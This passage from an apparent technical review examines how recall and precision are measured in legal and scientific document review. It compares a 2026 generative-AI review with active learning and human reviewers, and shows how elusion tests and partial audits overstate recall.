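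The check therefore covers high-ranked documents that the reviewer rejected and low-ranked ones that the reviewer kept. It can recover a relevant document that the reviewer wrongly rejected only if the software ranked it high, because nobody looks again at rejected documents with a low rank.

Recall rose nine points in the TREC simulation, but the results on the governor's emails were mixed. Compared with Christman's original full review, CAL with the check raised precision on the Virginia Tech emails from 91% to 96%, while recall fell from 97% to 96%. On restricted records, precision rose from 75% to 80%, but recall fell from 98% to 95%. The test was not fully independent, because Christman's second reading supplied both the second opinions and part of the gold standard.

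An invented example compares the check with having people re-read much more. Reviewers read the 4,750 flagged emails from the worked example, find 70% of the responsive ones and reject 98% of the irrelevant ones. The knee falls after the 1,000 top-ranked emails, which include 800 of the 950 responsive ones. All later readers are as accurate as the first, and their mistakes are independent.

| Check | Extra readings | End-to-end recall | Precision | Extra readings per extra responsive email |
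| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 67% | 90% | |
| Second look where reviewer and ranking disagree | 613 | 80% | 99% | 4 to 5 |
| Second reader for every rejected email | 4,009 | 86% | 85% | 20 |
| Second reader for everything, third for ties | 5,298 | 74% | 99% | 66 |

Having a second person read every rejected email finds the most responsive emails, because one is lost only if both people reject it. It also gives an irrelevant email two chances to be accepted. Majority voting is the most expensive option and finds fewer responsive emails, since two of the three readers have to recognise each one. All these gains shrink if the readers tend to miss the same emails, as they probably would with obliquely worded ones.

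Cormack and Grossman advise spending extra money on re-reading documents that a reviewer may have misjudged, rather than on going much deeper into the ranking or sampling low-ranked documents. Their results support this when reviewer error is the main reason relevant documents are missed. If the first pass has missed many relevant documents, re-reading the ones it flagged will not find them.

### Cheaper checks and blind labels

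Whoever runs the review can also mix known responsive documents into the queue and count how many the reviewers keep. Scholer and colleagues propose a version that uses duplicates, which they note is common practice with crowd workers but not with professional assessors. Fifty known responsive documents add only 50 readings per reviewer, plus the work of choosing them. If a reviewer keeps 40 of them, the reviewer's estimated recall is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With 200 documents and the same recall, the margin is about six points.

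The method measures the problem but doesn't recover any lost documents. It also overstates the reviewers' reliability if the known positives are obvious, as they tend to be when they come from a keyword search. A useful set needs to include positives that are hard to recognize, confirmed by an expert.

Comparing reviewers with one another is even cheaper. Barnett and Godjevac, consultants who found low agreement among legal review teams, recommended statistical quality control. Keeling and colleagues cite a reanalysis of TREC 2009 in which William Webber dropped reviewers whose share of positive labels was far from the median and reassigned their work to the others. The human results generally improved on all but one request. The comparison is fair only if reviewers receive similar batches, and it will not reveal mistakes they all make.

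Hiding the software's score and any earlier label keeps a second reader from copying them. It takes almost no effort, but it can withhold useful information. Cormack and Grossman leave open whether second readers should work blind, to reduce bias, or see the earlier opinion, to help them deliberate. At TREC 2009, Cormack and Mojdeh re-examined documents where their own labels conflicted with the software's scores, apparently without blinding, and got excellent results.

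Hiding the scores also doesn't hide that software selected everything in the queue. To hide that too, a team would have to mix in unflagged documents. Adding 1,000 of them to the 4,750 emails would increase the reading by 21%, and only about half of such batches would contain a responsive email.

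## A 2026 head-to-head comparison on one collection

In June 2026, the US law firm Redgrave LLP published *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, by Robert Keeling and three colleagues. They reviewed 45,004 documents twice, once with a language model and once with active learning and a team of human reviewers. The documents came from the drug maker Mallinckrodt's files in a public archive on the opioid industry.

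The legal test was deliberately hard. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that a document was responsive only if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for US rules on pharmaceutical marketing and controlled substances. A document that merely discussed opioid sales did not qualify.

- In the generative AI review, a lawyer wrote prompts for aiR for Review, Relativity's language-model tool, which then labelled every document. Everything it labelled responsive counted, and nobody checked it.
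- In the active-learning review, Relativity's older software ranked the documents and a team of 24 people read them, while the software retrained on their decisions. Only the documents that the reviewers kept counted.

A vendor did the second review, and Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) states that the reviewers did not know they were part of a study. Finally, a subject-matter expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of results. He marked 73 of them responsive, and his labels served as the gold standard.

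| | Generative AI | Active learning with reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
| Precision (95% confidence interval) | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |
| Responsive share of everything left out | 1% | 3% |
| Human hours | 18 | 1,123 |

Keeling's *Results Are In* calls the third row elusion. For the active-learning review, this row includes documents that people read and rejected, so it is broader than an elusion rate that covers only discarded documents nobody read.

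The recall intervals do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, both figures are based on only 73 documents, of which the language model found 64 and the active-learning review found 47.

### Filtered against unfiltered

Cormack and Grossman obtained the data from Redgrave and reanalysed it. They mainly object that the language model's recall was unfiltered, while the active-learning recall was filtered by human reviewers.

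They could correct for this because the reviewers had eventually labelled the whole collection. The team first read 34,409 documents in the order that the software chose, and later labelled the remaining 10,595. Cormack and Grossman could therefore work out what would have happened if the reviewers had also had the final say on the language model's selections. The counts below are per 1,000 documents and follow approximately from the published percentages:

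| | Documents selected | Responsive documents among them | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active learning, unfiltered | 765 | 71 | 97.2% | 9% |
| Generative AI, unfiltered | 224 | 64 | 88% | 29% |
| Active learning, filtered | 120 | 47 | 64% | 39% |
| Generative AI, filtered | | 43 or 44 | 59.5% | |

The headline comparison is between the second and third rows. In both like-for-like comparisons, active learning has higher recall, although Cormack and Grossman consider the remaining differences too small to matter much.

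The first and third rows show the effect of human review. The reviewers saw 71 of the 73 responsive documents and rejected 24 of them, so reviewer recall was about 66%. They also rejected about 89% of the irrelevant documents. Precision rose from 9% to 39%, and recall fell from 97% to 64%. Over the whole collection, they removed roughly 28,000 irrelevant documents and 1,100 responsive ones.

Across the whole sample, including documents the software had not selected, the reviewers labelled 34% of the documents the expert called responsive as not responsive. Even a perfect classifier would therefore have produced an end-to-end recall of only about 66%. That is why the two filtered results are so close, even though the classifiers' own recall differed by nine points.

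The reviewers in Project A, the case Keeling used in 2020 to argue for human review, kept 95% of the responsive documents and 55% of the irrelevant ones. This team kept 66% and 11%. Responsive documents made up 78% of what the Project A reviewers read but 9% of what this team read, so the difference fits the theory that people miss more when targets are rare. But the legal test was also harder here, and the team and the expert may have understood it differently.

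Cormack and Grossman's unfiltered comparison also has a weakness, because active learning reached 97.2% recall by selecting 76% of the collection, whereas the language model selected 22%. A company that handed over the larger set would send about ten irrelevant documents with each responsive one. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that using the active-learning result unfiltered would probably be disproportionate, and that the language model can outperform active learning at some points in the ranking. By their figures, the language model did not have higher recall at the actual cutoffs, but it produced far fewer false positives.

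The original comparison is still useful to a company choosing between two complete procedures, one with human review and one without, but it provides little evidence about which classifier is better.

### The missing hours

Keeling reports that the AI workflow cut human time by about 98%, from 1,123 hours to 18. Relativity also advertises that figure on the study's download page, *Putting Gen AI to the Test*. The comparison again mixes filtered and unfiltered review, because the 18 hours include no time for reading the documents the language model flagged.

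Keeling does say that the model would send more documents for potential human review because it flags more broadly. The model flagged about 10,000 across the collection. If the 1,123 hours cover the 34,409 documents read in the main review, the team read about 31 an hour. Checking the flagged documents at that speed would take about 330 hours and bring the total to roughly 350. This would cut the hours by 69%, with end-to-end recall of 59.5% instead of 64%.

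Whether to skip the human pass depends on what mistakes cost. Compared with the filtered active-learning result, the unfiltered AI result contains 17 more responsive documents per 1,000 in the collection, but also 87 more irrelevant ones. Using the earlier prices of $50 for a miss, $20 for a wrongly accepted document and $1 for a review, the two come out almost level:

| Cost per 1,000 documents | Generative AI, unfiltered | Active learning, filtered |
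| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed documents | $450 | $1,300 |
| Wrongly accepted documents | $3,200 | $1,460 |
| Human reading | $0 | $765 |
| Total | $3,650 | $3,525 |

The AI total leaves out the 18 hours of legal work and Relativity's charges. But a reviewer who reads 31 documents an hour at $40 an hour costs about $1.30 a document, and at that price the active-learning total rises to about $3,760. If some of the irrelevant documents contained privileged or confidential material, the human pass would be much easier to justify.

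### A model trained on 2,000 labels

Cormack and Grossman also tested two of their own methods on the same collection. One of them, CAL, was retrained after every decision. When the reviewers' decisions were final, CAL found more responsive documents than either Relativity tool for the same amount of reading.

The other was S-CAL, the variant that learns from a fixed sample. It trained on the reviewers' labels for 2,000 documents, none of them from the expert's sample, then ranked the whole collection. The researchers ran it 20 times to see how much the result depended on which documents it learned from. At the team's reading speed, labelling 2,000 documents would take about 65 hours, compared with the 18 hours spent on the AI workflow, though S-CAL needs only first-level reviewers' labels.

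S-CAL estimates how recall and precision change as the cutoff moves down the ranking, so a team can choose a cutoff to suit the case. The language model had only two useful settings. The strict setting accepted documents the model had labelled "responsive" or "highly responsive". The liberal setting also accepted those labelled "marginal" and those that had produced an error. The model reached its headline recall of 88% only with the liberal setting.

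The next table compares each set of labels with the expert's, using overlap and the equivalent F1. The S-CAL figure is for the point where its estimates of recall and precision were equal.

| Labels compared with the expert's | Overlap | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI, strict setting | 42.1% | 0.59 |
| S-CAL | 36.1% | 0.53 |
| Human reviewers | 32.2% | 0.49 |
| Generative AI, liberal setting | 27.5% | 0.43 |

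S-CAL agreed with the expert slightly more than the reviewers who labeled its training data did, but the four-point difference is smaller than the sampling error of around seven or eight points on each overlap figure. A model can agree with an expert more than its reviewers do because training on many labels tends to teach it their shared pattern rather than the occasional mistakes. It would still learn any mistake that the reviewers made consistently.

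Cormack and Grossman conclude that S-CAL was as effective as the language model. The data are consistent with that, but the language model's strict setting has the highest score in the table. It also scored ten points above the human reviewers without anyone checking its output. Precision-first labelling is most useful in a situation like this, where the second pass was weak and finding each additional relevant document required reading many documents.

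### The check that indicated 100% recall

The active-learning review had passed its own quality check. When the review stopped, people sampled the documents nobody had reviewed and found no responsive ones, so the software reported 100% recall. The expert's random sample of the whole collection gave an estimated recall of 64%.

The working paper explains the gap in a passage quoted in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for ACEDS, a professional association of e-discovery specialists. The check covered only the documents the software had discarded, so it could not find responsive documents that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected.

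The formula makes this plain:

estimated recall = documents reviewers kept / (documents reviewers kept + estimated responsive documents in the discarded set)

The reviewers kept 120 of every 1,000 documents in the collection. The check found no responsive documents in the discarded set, so its recall estimate was 120/120, or 100%. The expert's sample suggests that the discarded set did contain about two responsive documents per 1,000 in the collection. If the check had detected them, the estimate would still have been 120/122, or 98%. A larger sample from the discarded set would not have helped much, because 24 of the 26 missed documents were outside that set.

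The formula also assumes that reviewers were right about every document they kept. The expert agreed with them on only 47 of the 120.

The wrong rejections may also have harmed the ranking, because the software trained on them as if they were correct. When a reviewer rejects a responsive document, the software learns to rank similar ones lower, perhaps so low that nobody reads them. Cameron stresses this feedback, but it probably explains little of the missing 36%. The software still showed reviewers 97% of the responsive documents, though they had to read three-quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman's CAL trained on the same reviewers' labels and reached the same recall with less reading, so the flawed labels did not prevent a better ranking.

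Keeling and his co-authors note that the 64% reflects the reviewers, the vendor's quality control and the calibration process together, and is not a property of the algorithm. Cameron accepts this and argues that it is why a check must cover people and software as one process.

### Correction or persuasion?

After the blind reading, the expert re-examined 151 documents that he had called not responsive but the language model had called responsive. This time he could see the model's explanation and the passages it cited. He changed 10 to responsive and, according to Cameron, moved another six to "borderline".

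Keeling reads this as evidence that the tool can help an expert catch his own mistakes. The expert stood by his original decision on most of the documents, so he did not simply defer to the tool. If he was right to change the ten, his blind reading had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%.

Cameron points out that the experiment cannot show whether the model's reasoning corrected the expert or only persuaded them. No second expert judged whether the ten changes were right. The test also ran in only one direction, because nobody used the model's reasoning to challenge the documents that the expert had called responsive. A tired reader might accept a fluent explanation with citations whether or not it is sound, and Cameron regards the result as an example of automation bias.

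Neither interpretation is secure, because nobody measured how many decisions the expert would have changed on a second reading without the AI. The Virginia archivist who reread Governor Kaine's emails contradicted many of his own earlier labels without seeing any explanations from software, so some of the ten changes in 151 could be ordinary inconsistency. A better experiment would have the expert reread some documents with the explanations and some without, include documents from both sides of the disagreement, and have another expert judge the changes blind.

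Whether the ten changes were correct makes little difference to the main result. If all ten were, the language model's recall would rise from 88% to 89% and its precision from 29% to 33%. The active-learning review's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten its reviewers had kept.

It matters more for anyone who plans to show reviewers these explanations during the second pass. If the explanations help reviewers correct their mistakes, reviewer recall should rise. If reviewers merely find them persuasive, they will also keep more false positives, and their check on the classifier will be less independent. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that a model's explanations may not reflect how it reached its label and may lead reviewers to rely on it too much. They recommend that reviewers first read blind, then openly examine every conflict and log every change.

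### How far the result carries

The study covers one legal matter, one team of reviewers, one expert and one attempt at writing prompts. A different team could have changed the filtered results substantially. Redgrave has kept its prompts and its method of developing them confidential, so nobody else can repeat the AI review or tell how much of its performance came from unusually good prompts.

The subject may also have favoured the language model. Cormack and Grossman note that the opioid litigation attracted extensive press coverage and commentary, and results from such a well-known dispute may not carry over to an obscure one. If the model's training data included much of that commentary, it would start with background knowledge that it would lack about a private company's internal dispute.

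Prevalence is another difficulty. The 45,004 documents are a small, non-random part of a collection of 1.4 million, and about 7.3% of the 45,004 were responsive. The working paper calls this low and suggests that precision would have been better at the intended 20% to 25%. Cormack and Grossman object that they know of no evidence for this. They add that if it were true, a lower prevalence in the full collection would make the tools do worse there.

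The suggestion is sound arithmetic if the error rates stay the same. On its liberal setting, the language model wrongly flagged about 17% of the irrelevant documents. Keeping that rate and its recall fixed, precision would vary as follows:

| Prevalence | Precision | Share of the collection flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 7.3% | 29% | 22% |
| 22.5% | 60% | 33% |

In the example of 100,000 emails with 1,000 responsive ones, the model would flag about 18,000. The broad classifier assumed in that example flagged 4,750 and had higher recall. Precision can be high even at low prevalence. The winning teams at TREC 2009 had 69% to 91% precision on requests with a prevalence of about 1%, but they involved people throughout and probably had easier legal tests to apply.

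Everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Relativity promotes the study as independent and publishes Keeling's summary of it on its blog. Cimplifi calls its role neutral, but it sells AI-assisted review. Cormack and Grossman developed the methods they found to be as good as or better than Relativity's. Redgrave deserves some credit for giving them the data, because without it nobody outside the firm could have separated the classifiers' results from the reviewers' decisions.

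### The other 2026 study

In the same year, Keeling, Ray Mangum, Amy Hanke and Alyssa Ogden published another test of aiR for Review, the 1,600-document comparison mentioned earlier. Keeling and colleagues gave its recall as 89% in a pre-publication version, but the published article reports 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision.

The recall is close to the 88% in the Redgrave study, but the precision is about three times as high. The higher precision doesn't necessarily mean that the tool worked better. If half of the 1,600 documents had been relevant, the error rates from the Redgrave study would have given 84% precision. The gold standards also differ. In the real matter, the human reviewers' decisions were the standard, so if the tool found a relevant document that the reviewers had missed, it would count as the tool's mistake.

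The study had no competing classifier and no separate expert, so it cannot show whether the tool was better than active learning or more accurate than the reviewers. It also tested the tool on a harder labelling task, identifying the particular legal issues a document raised. Results on this task were more mixed, and accuracy often depended on the nuances of the issue. Performance on relevance also varied with the type of document, which is a reason to measure recall separately for emails, spreadsheets and other kinds of file before relying on a single overall figure.

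## Audits of what was discarded: how false negatives go unnoticed

Redgrave's reviewers found far less than their own quality check indicated. The best-known example of this problem is a 1985 experiment on the files of a train accident. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, worked with the two lead defence lawyers and two paralegals who knew the case well. The lawyers made 51 requests and said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents on each issue. For each request, a paralegal searched just under 40,000 documents with IBM's full-text search system, and a lawyer read the results and asked for changes. They repeated this until the lawyer stated in writing that the search had found more than 75%. Across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%.

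To measure recall, they had to find documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the database was relevant, so a random sample of manageable size would have contained too few misses. They therefore sampled only the parts of the database where they expected to find relevant documents, and gave the samples to the lawyers as if they were ordinary search results. They did not count misses elsewhere, so the 20% recall figure is an upper limit. The experiment took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

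The searches failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. Critics called the event an "accident", but people who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One search used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

The searchers also lowered recall by narrowing their queries. Some single words returned more than 10,000 documents, so the searchers required other words to appear as well. A query like this finds a relevant document only if the searcher thinks of every required word and the document contains them all. With five required words, that makes ten conditions. If each is met with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others, the query finds 0.7 to the power of 10, or 2.8%, of the relevant documents. Narrowing a query usually raises precision, so the results can look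 better even as recall falls.

### Why precision is visible and recall is not

People who read flagged documents see every false positive, so they learn the precision of the first pass, but they learn nothing about its recall because nobody opens the documents it missed. Grossman and Cormack conclude from Blair and Maron's 1985 experiment that people often mistake high precision for high recall. That is plausible, but Blair and Maron's own test of it was inconclusive. Precision averaged 85.4% on the requests where the lawyers accepted the first set of results, compared with 79.0% overall, and the difference was not statistically significant.

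Blair and Maron's other explanation is that people recognise a document far more easily than they remember one. When they showed the lawyers the same documents several times, the lawyers' decisions were almost perfectly consistent. But nobody could remember 350,000 pages well enough to notice what was missing. Grossman and Cormack also cite a 2009 experiment by Maureen Dostert and Diane Kelly, in which most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, although average recall was 7%.

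Medical researchers call a related error partial verification bias. If a clinic gives a confirmatory scan to everyone who tests positive for a disease but to few who test negative, the scans will reveal most of the false positives and hardly any of the false negatives. The test will then seem to have higher recall than it does.

The strict classifier from the worked example, which finds 600 of the 1,000 responsive emails, shows how large the error can be. If people check only the flagged emails, they find no misses, and recall appears to be 100%. If they also check a random 1% of the other emails, they read 993 more and find about four responsive ones. Counting these as only four misses gives a recall of 600/604, or 99.3%. But each email in the 1% sample represents a hundred, so the four misses represent 400, and the true recall is 60%.

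### What an elusion test measures

In an elusion test, people read a random sample of the discarded set and count the responsive documents. Multiplying the responsive share of the sample by the size of the discarded set gives the estimated number of misses. As in Redgrave's check, estimated recall is the number of positives found divided by the sum of that number and the estimated misses.

The elusion rate looks reassuringly small when positives are rare, even if the classifier has missed many of them:

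| | Strict classifier | Broad classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emails in the discarded set | 99,333 | 95,250 |
| Responsive emails among them | 400 | 50 |
| Elusion rate | 0.40% | 0.05% |
| Classifier's recall | 60% | 95% |
| Responsive emails expected in a sample of 500 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the sample contains none | 13% | 77% |

An elusion rate means little without the prevalence. When the classifier flags only a small part of the collection, recall is roughly 1 − (elusion rate / prevalence). An elusion rate of 0.4% means the classifier missed about 40% of the positives if prevalence is 1%, but only about 4% if prevalence is 10%.

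A small sample also leaves recall very uncertain. If people find two responsive emails among 500 from the strict classifier's discarded set, the 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from 0.05% to 1.4%. That means between about 50 and 1,430 missed emails, and recall between 30% and 93%. Even if they find none, the elusion rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean nearly 600 missed emails and recall of about 50%.

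Repeating the test until it passes weakens it further, for the same reason that Lewis and colleagues warn against ending a review at the first estimate to reach the target. Suppose a team keeps drawing fresh samples of 500 discarded emails until one contains no responsive emails. With the strict classifier's 400 misses still in the discarded set, each sample has a 13% chance of passing, and at least one of five will pass about half the time.

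### How large the sample has to be

Suppose people label a random sample of the whole collection and then check how many of its positives the process found. The number of positives the sample must contain is approximately:

positives needed = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) / margin²

To measure recall of 80% to within five percentage points at 95% confidence (a z-score of 1.96), the sample needs 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246 positives. At 1% prevalence, people have to label about 24,600 random items to find that many.

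| Margin of error | Positives needed | Items to label at 10% prevalence | Items to label at 1% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 62 | 620 | 6,200 |
| 5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 24,600 |
| 3 points | 683 | 6,830 | 68,300 |

These figures assume a very large collection. For a collection of 100,000 emails, a five-point margin takes fewer labels, about 19,800, because the sample is a substantial part of the collection. That is still four times the 4,750 emails that people read in the second pass.

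Sampling only the discarded set saves some of this work, but not most of it. If a classifier flagged 2,000 emails and 800 of them were responsive, people would need to label about 16,000 of the other 98,000 to get the same margin of error. The rule from Lewis and colleagues needs only 14 positives because it just tests whether recall has reached 80%. It gives little idea of how far above 80% recall is.

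### Rejections that the test leaves out

Every elusion test leaves out the documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected, the same gap that undermined Redgrave's check. The next table shows how much this can matter by applying a perfectly accurate elusion test to the worked example's broad classifier, with the careful reviewers (95% reviewer recall) and with the weak ones (60%).

| | Careful reviewers | Weak reviewers |
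| --- | --- | --- |
| Emails kept, rightly or wrongly | 979 | 646 |
| Responsive emails they rejected | 47 | 380 |
| Responsive emails in the discarded set | 50 | 50 |
| Recall according to the elusion test | 95% | 93% |
| True end-to-end recall | 90% | 57% |

The test barely distinguishes a good review from a bad one.

Reviewers who keep too much make the result look better, because each wrongly kept document is counted as a relevant document found. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues describe an example from the lawsuit over the failed Irish insurer in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*. Four barristers reviewed similar batches for one topic. By the 35th batch, three were marking 3%, 25% and 59% of the documents relevant, while the fourth was still marking 100%. He had gradually adopted a much broader idea of relevance than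 his colleagues.

### Who reads the sample

The same project compared elusion tests with a better check. For each topic reviewed with the commercial provider's tool, the team ran two elusion tests, one read by the original pair of reviewers and one by a different pair. For six topics they also had an independent reviewer judge a sample blind. That sample included documents the original reviewers had rejected, so it could catch their mistakes. The table gives recall according to each check:

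| Topic | Blind sample | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, different reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |
| Average | 57% | 70% | 69% |

The elusion tests usually gave higher estimates of recall, but they were erratic. On topic 10, which had no blind sample, the estimate was 89% from one pair's readings and 15% from the other's. On topic 6, the estimates were 98% and 100%. Harbison and colleagues attribute this to a vague definition of relevance, which let readers justify rejecting practically every document in the sample.

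They think elusion tests overstate recall because the readers know that every relevant document they find will lower the score, and so apply a stricter standard of relevance than in the main review. O'Halloran and colleagues, who worked on the same project, make a similar complaint about recall targets in general. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

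The incentive exists, but the table doesn't prove it caused the gap. Leaving out reviewers' wrong rejections would raise the elusion figures even if everyone applied the same standard. Ordinary disagreement about relevance could explain much of the variation between pairs. Two of the researchers also developed the competing CAL tool, which had higher recall than the provider's tool on all six blind samples.

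Using different readers did not solve the problem, because an elusion sample comes entirely from the discarded set and any reader who knows this will expect to find almost nothing relevant. A reader who can't tell where each document came from doesn't have that expectation, or a reason to judge some documents more strictly than others.

Blinding doesn't help if the reader and the classifier fail to recognize the same relevant documents. Blair and Maron looked for documents about "trap correction", a technical issue in their case, and found that others called it the "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and people who tested it in another city called it the "air truck". Tracing these names took more than 40 hours, and they stopped only because they ran out of time. An auditor who read an email about the air truck would probably label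 it irrelevant, and the audit would record a miss as a correct rejection.

Wrong rejections can create such a blind spot when the software learns from them. Harbison and colleagues saw reviewers begin to treat certain words as signs of relevance, usually incorrectly, and keep doing so even though their briefing notes gave the correct definition. A classifier trained on their decisions would learn the same rule. If the team then tests it on other labels from the same reviewers, it will score well for reproducing their mistake.

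### Documents that never enter the audit

Some gold standards contain only what the systems being tested have found. O'Halloran and colleagues describe the pooling method, in which people judge the documents that the competing systems rank highest and use those judgements to score all the systems. Suppose one classifier finds 600 of 1,000 responsive emails, another finds 650, and together they find 750. Their recall appears to be 80% and 87% when measured against those 750, but it is really 60% and 65%.

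Pooling distorts a comparison between classifiers less than it distorts the recall figures themselves. In this example, both figures are too high by the same proportion, so the better classifier still comes out ahead. Grossman and colleagues looked for selection bias in the evaluation method used at TREC in 2016 and found no evidence that such bias could have changed the ranking of the systems. But a company can't use a recall figure from a pool to tell a court what share of its relevant documents it has found. The blind samples in the Irish case gave a stricter test, because the recall formula also counted relevant documents that neither tool had shown to a reviewer.

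Filtering before the classifier hides losses in a similar way. Suppose a keyword search retains 700 of the 1,000 responsive emails and the classifier then finds 95% of those, or 665. An accurate elusion test on the classifier's discarded set will put recall at 95%, although the whole process has found only 66.5% of the responsive emails. Grossman and Cormack note that lawyers have traditionally presumed everything outside the keyword results to be non-responsive. Even Blair and Maron's 20% measures recall within a database that the defence team had already selected, not within everything the organisations involved held.

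Documents that the software can't read are also easy to overlook. A scanned letter with no searchable text may get a very low score or no score at all. If it gets no score, it may not be in the set the team samples from. If it is in the sample, the auditor needs to see the original, because an auditor who sees only the extracted text will see a blank page and reject it.

An audit doesn't cover documents that arrive after it. Suppose a company has measured 95% recall on its 100,000 emails, with the classifier finding 950 of 1,000 responsive ones. Another 20,000 emails then arrive from a department that uses different terms for the product. If 300 of these are responsive and the classifier finds only 100 of them, its recall on the combined collection is 1,050 out of 1,300, or 81%. The company won't see this drop in its records, because the 95% figure is still correct for the old emails.

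### Two audits from 2026

Researchers who review scientific literature face the same problem when a language model screens the papers. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews research on using such models to judge whether software behaves correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 read the titles and abstracts of the 2,245 distinct records found in the search, kept 178 and excluded 2,067. Mughal and Bilal then independently judged all 178 and a random 10% of the exclusions, without seeing the model's decisions.

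| Model's decision | Records | Checked by people | Relevant among those checked | Estimated relevant in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | 178 | 178 | 114 | 114 |
| Excluded | 2,067 | 207 | 1 | 10 |

Mughal and Bilal report 99.1% recall (114 out of 115) on the records they checked, but they checked every record the model kept and only a tenth of those it excluded. The one miss they found therefore represents about ten, and recall over the whole search is about 114 out of 124, or 92%. The strict classifier's 99.3% overstates recall for the same reason, and by much more.

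They report most of what a reader needs to make this correction. They estimate that about nine relevant records remain among the 1,860 exclusions nobody checked, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 50, but they don't recalculate recall. That interval would put recall between 69% and 99%. About half of the records that reached full-text assessment qualified, so they estimate that nine missed records would mean about four more studies. In the worst case, they note, those studies could reverse one finding, that a narrow majority of the studies (42 of 83) needed no written specification.

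The researchers treated a record as irrelevant when one of them chose "maybe" and the other "exclude". That is a reasonable way to keep a review manageable, but in an audit of exclusions it tends to lower the count of misses, and it probably did so here.

The database search may have missed more relevant studies than the model did. By following citations, the researchers added 29 studies to the 54 they had found through the search. The citation search covered work outside the three databases and ran until August rather than May, so not all 29 are failures of the original search. Still, 29 is far more than the four studies that the model probably excluded wrongly, and sampling the model's exclusions could not have revealed the 29.

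Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, used a language model to screen papers about the heat that human activity releases in cities. People checked all the rejections in which the model had low confidence. That left 2,497 rejections with medium or high confidence, which the team audited in three steps:

1. The same model screened all 2,497 again under the same rules. It picked out 154 for another look, and people eventually kept 25 of them.
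2. The team drew a random sample of 150 from the 2,343 papers that the model had rejected again. None of the 90 high-confidence rejections was relevant. Nine of the 60 medium-confidence ones looked promising, but none qualified after a full reading.
3. Because nine seemed a lot, the team checked all the remaining medium-confidence rejections and found 12 more papers that qualified.

The sample contained no confirmed misses. A team that looked only at that result would have stopped at the second step and lost the 12 papers. Li and colleagues avoided this by treating near misses as a warning. If the medium-confidence group had 600 papers, a sample of 60 would contain none of the 12 more than a quarter of the time.

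The first step runs the same model twice. Its decisions vary from one run to the next, so the second run can recover papers that the first rejected by chance. It won't recover papers that the model consistently misclassifies, so agreement between the two runs is weak evidence that a rejection is correct.

Li and colleagues accepted the high-confidence rejections because they found no relevant papers in a sample of 90, which put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 4%. That 4% is a share of the rejected papers, not of the relevant ones. They sampled the medium-confidence group more heavily, so the high-confidence group must have contained at least 1,400 papers. If 4% of those were relevant, the team would have missed 56 papers when it had collected 580, giving a recall of about 91%, or somewhat lower if the group was larger. This would do limited harm to a review that did not aim for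 a complete bibliography, but a company with a duty to hand over documents would need a larger sample.

### A blind sample from every group

Sampling every group of documents, including those that reviewers rejected, avoids most of these errors. The example below uses the broad classifier and the weak reviewers. An expert judges 2,100 emails in random order, without knowing which group each came from. The last column scales each group's result up to the group's full size, as the TREC organisers did in 2009.

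| Group | Emails | Sample | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept by reviewers | 646 | 200 | 176 | 568 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 4,104 | 400 | 37 | 380 |
| Discarded set | 95,250 | 1,500 | 1 | 64 |

End-to-end recall is 568 / (568 + 380 + 64), or 56%, close to the true 57%. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 176 / 214, or 82%. An elusion test based on the same 1,500 discarded emails would give 91%.

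The sample also shows that reviewers rejected about six times as many responsive emails as the classifier missed, so the team should have someone re-read the rejected emails rather than review emails further down the ranking.

The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, and roughly half of it comes from the single email found in the discarded set. A simple random sample of 2,100 emails would contain only about 21 responsive ones and have a margin of about 21 points. Dividing the sample by group therefore halves the margin for the same number of emails read, but precise estimates still require reading many emails.

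Any documents that an earlier filter removed or that the software could not read should form further groups, each with its own sample. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a single validation sample across the full collection when a review combines several methods, which serves the same purpose. The team should also keep the expert's labels out of the training data. Otherwise the classifier will learn to find the sampled emails in particular, and recall will be higher on the sample than on the rest.

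Even with a well-designed sample, two experts could reach quite different recall figures because they judge the documents differently. In the Irish project, the lawyers who checked the reviewers' work agreed with them on 69% to 93% of documents, depending on the topic, and the paired reviewers agreed with each other about as often.

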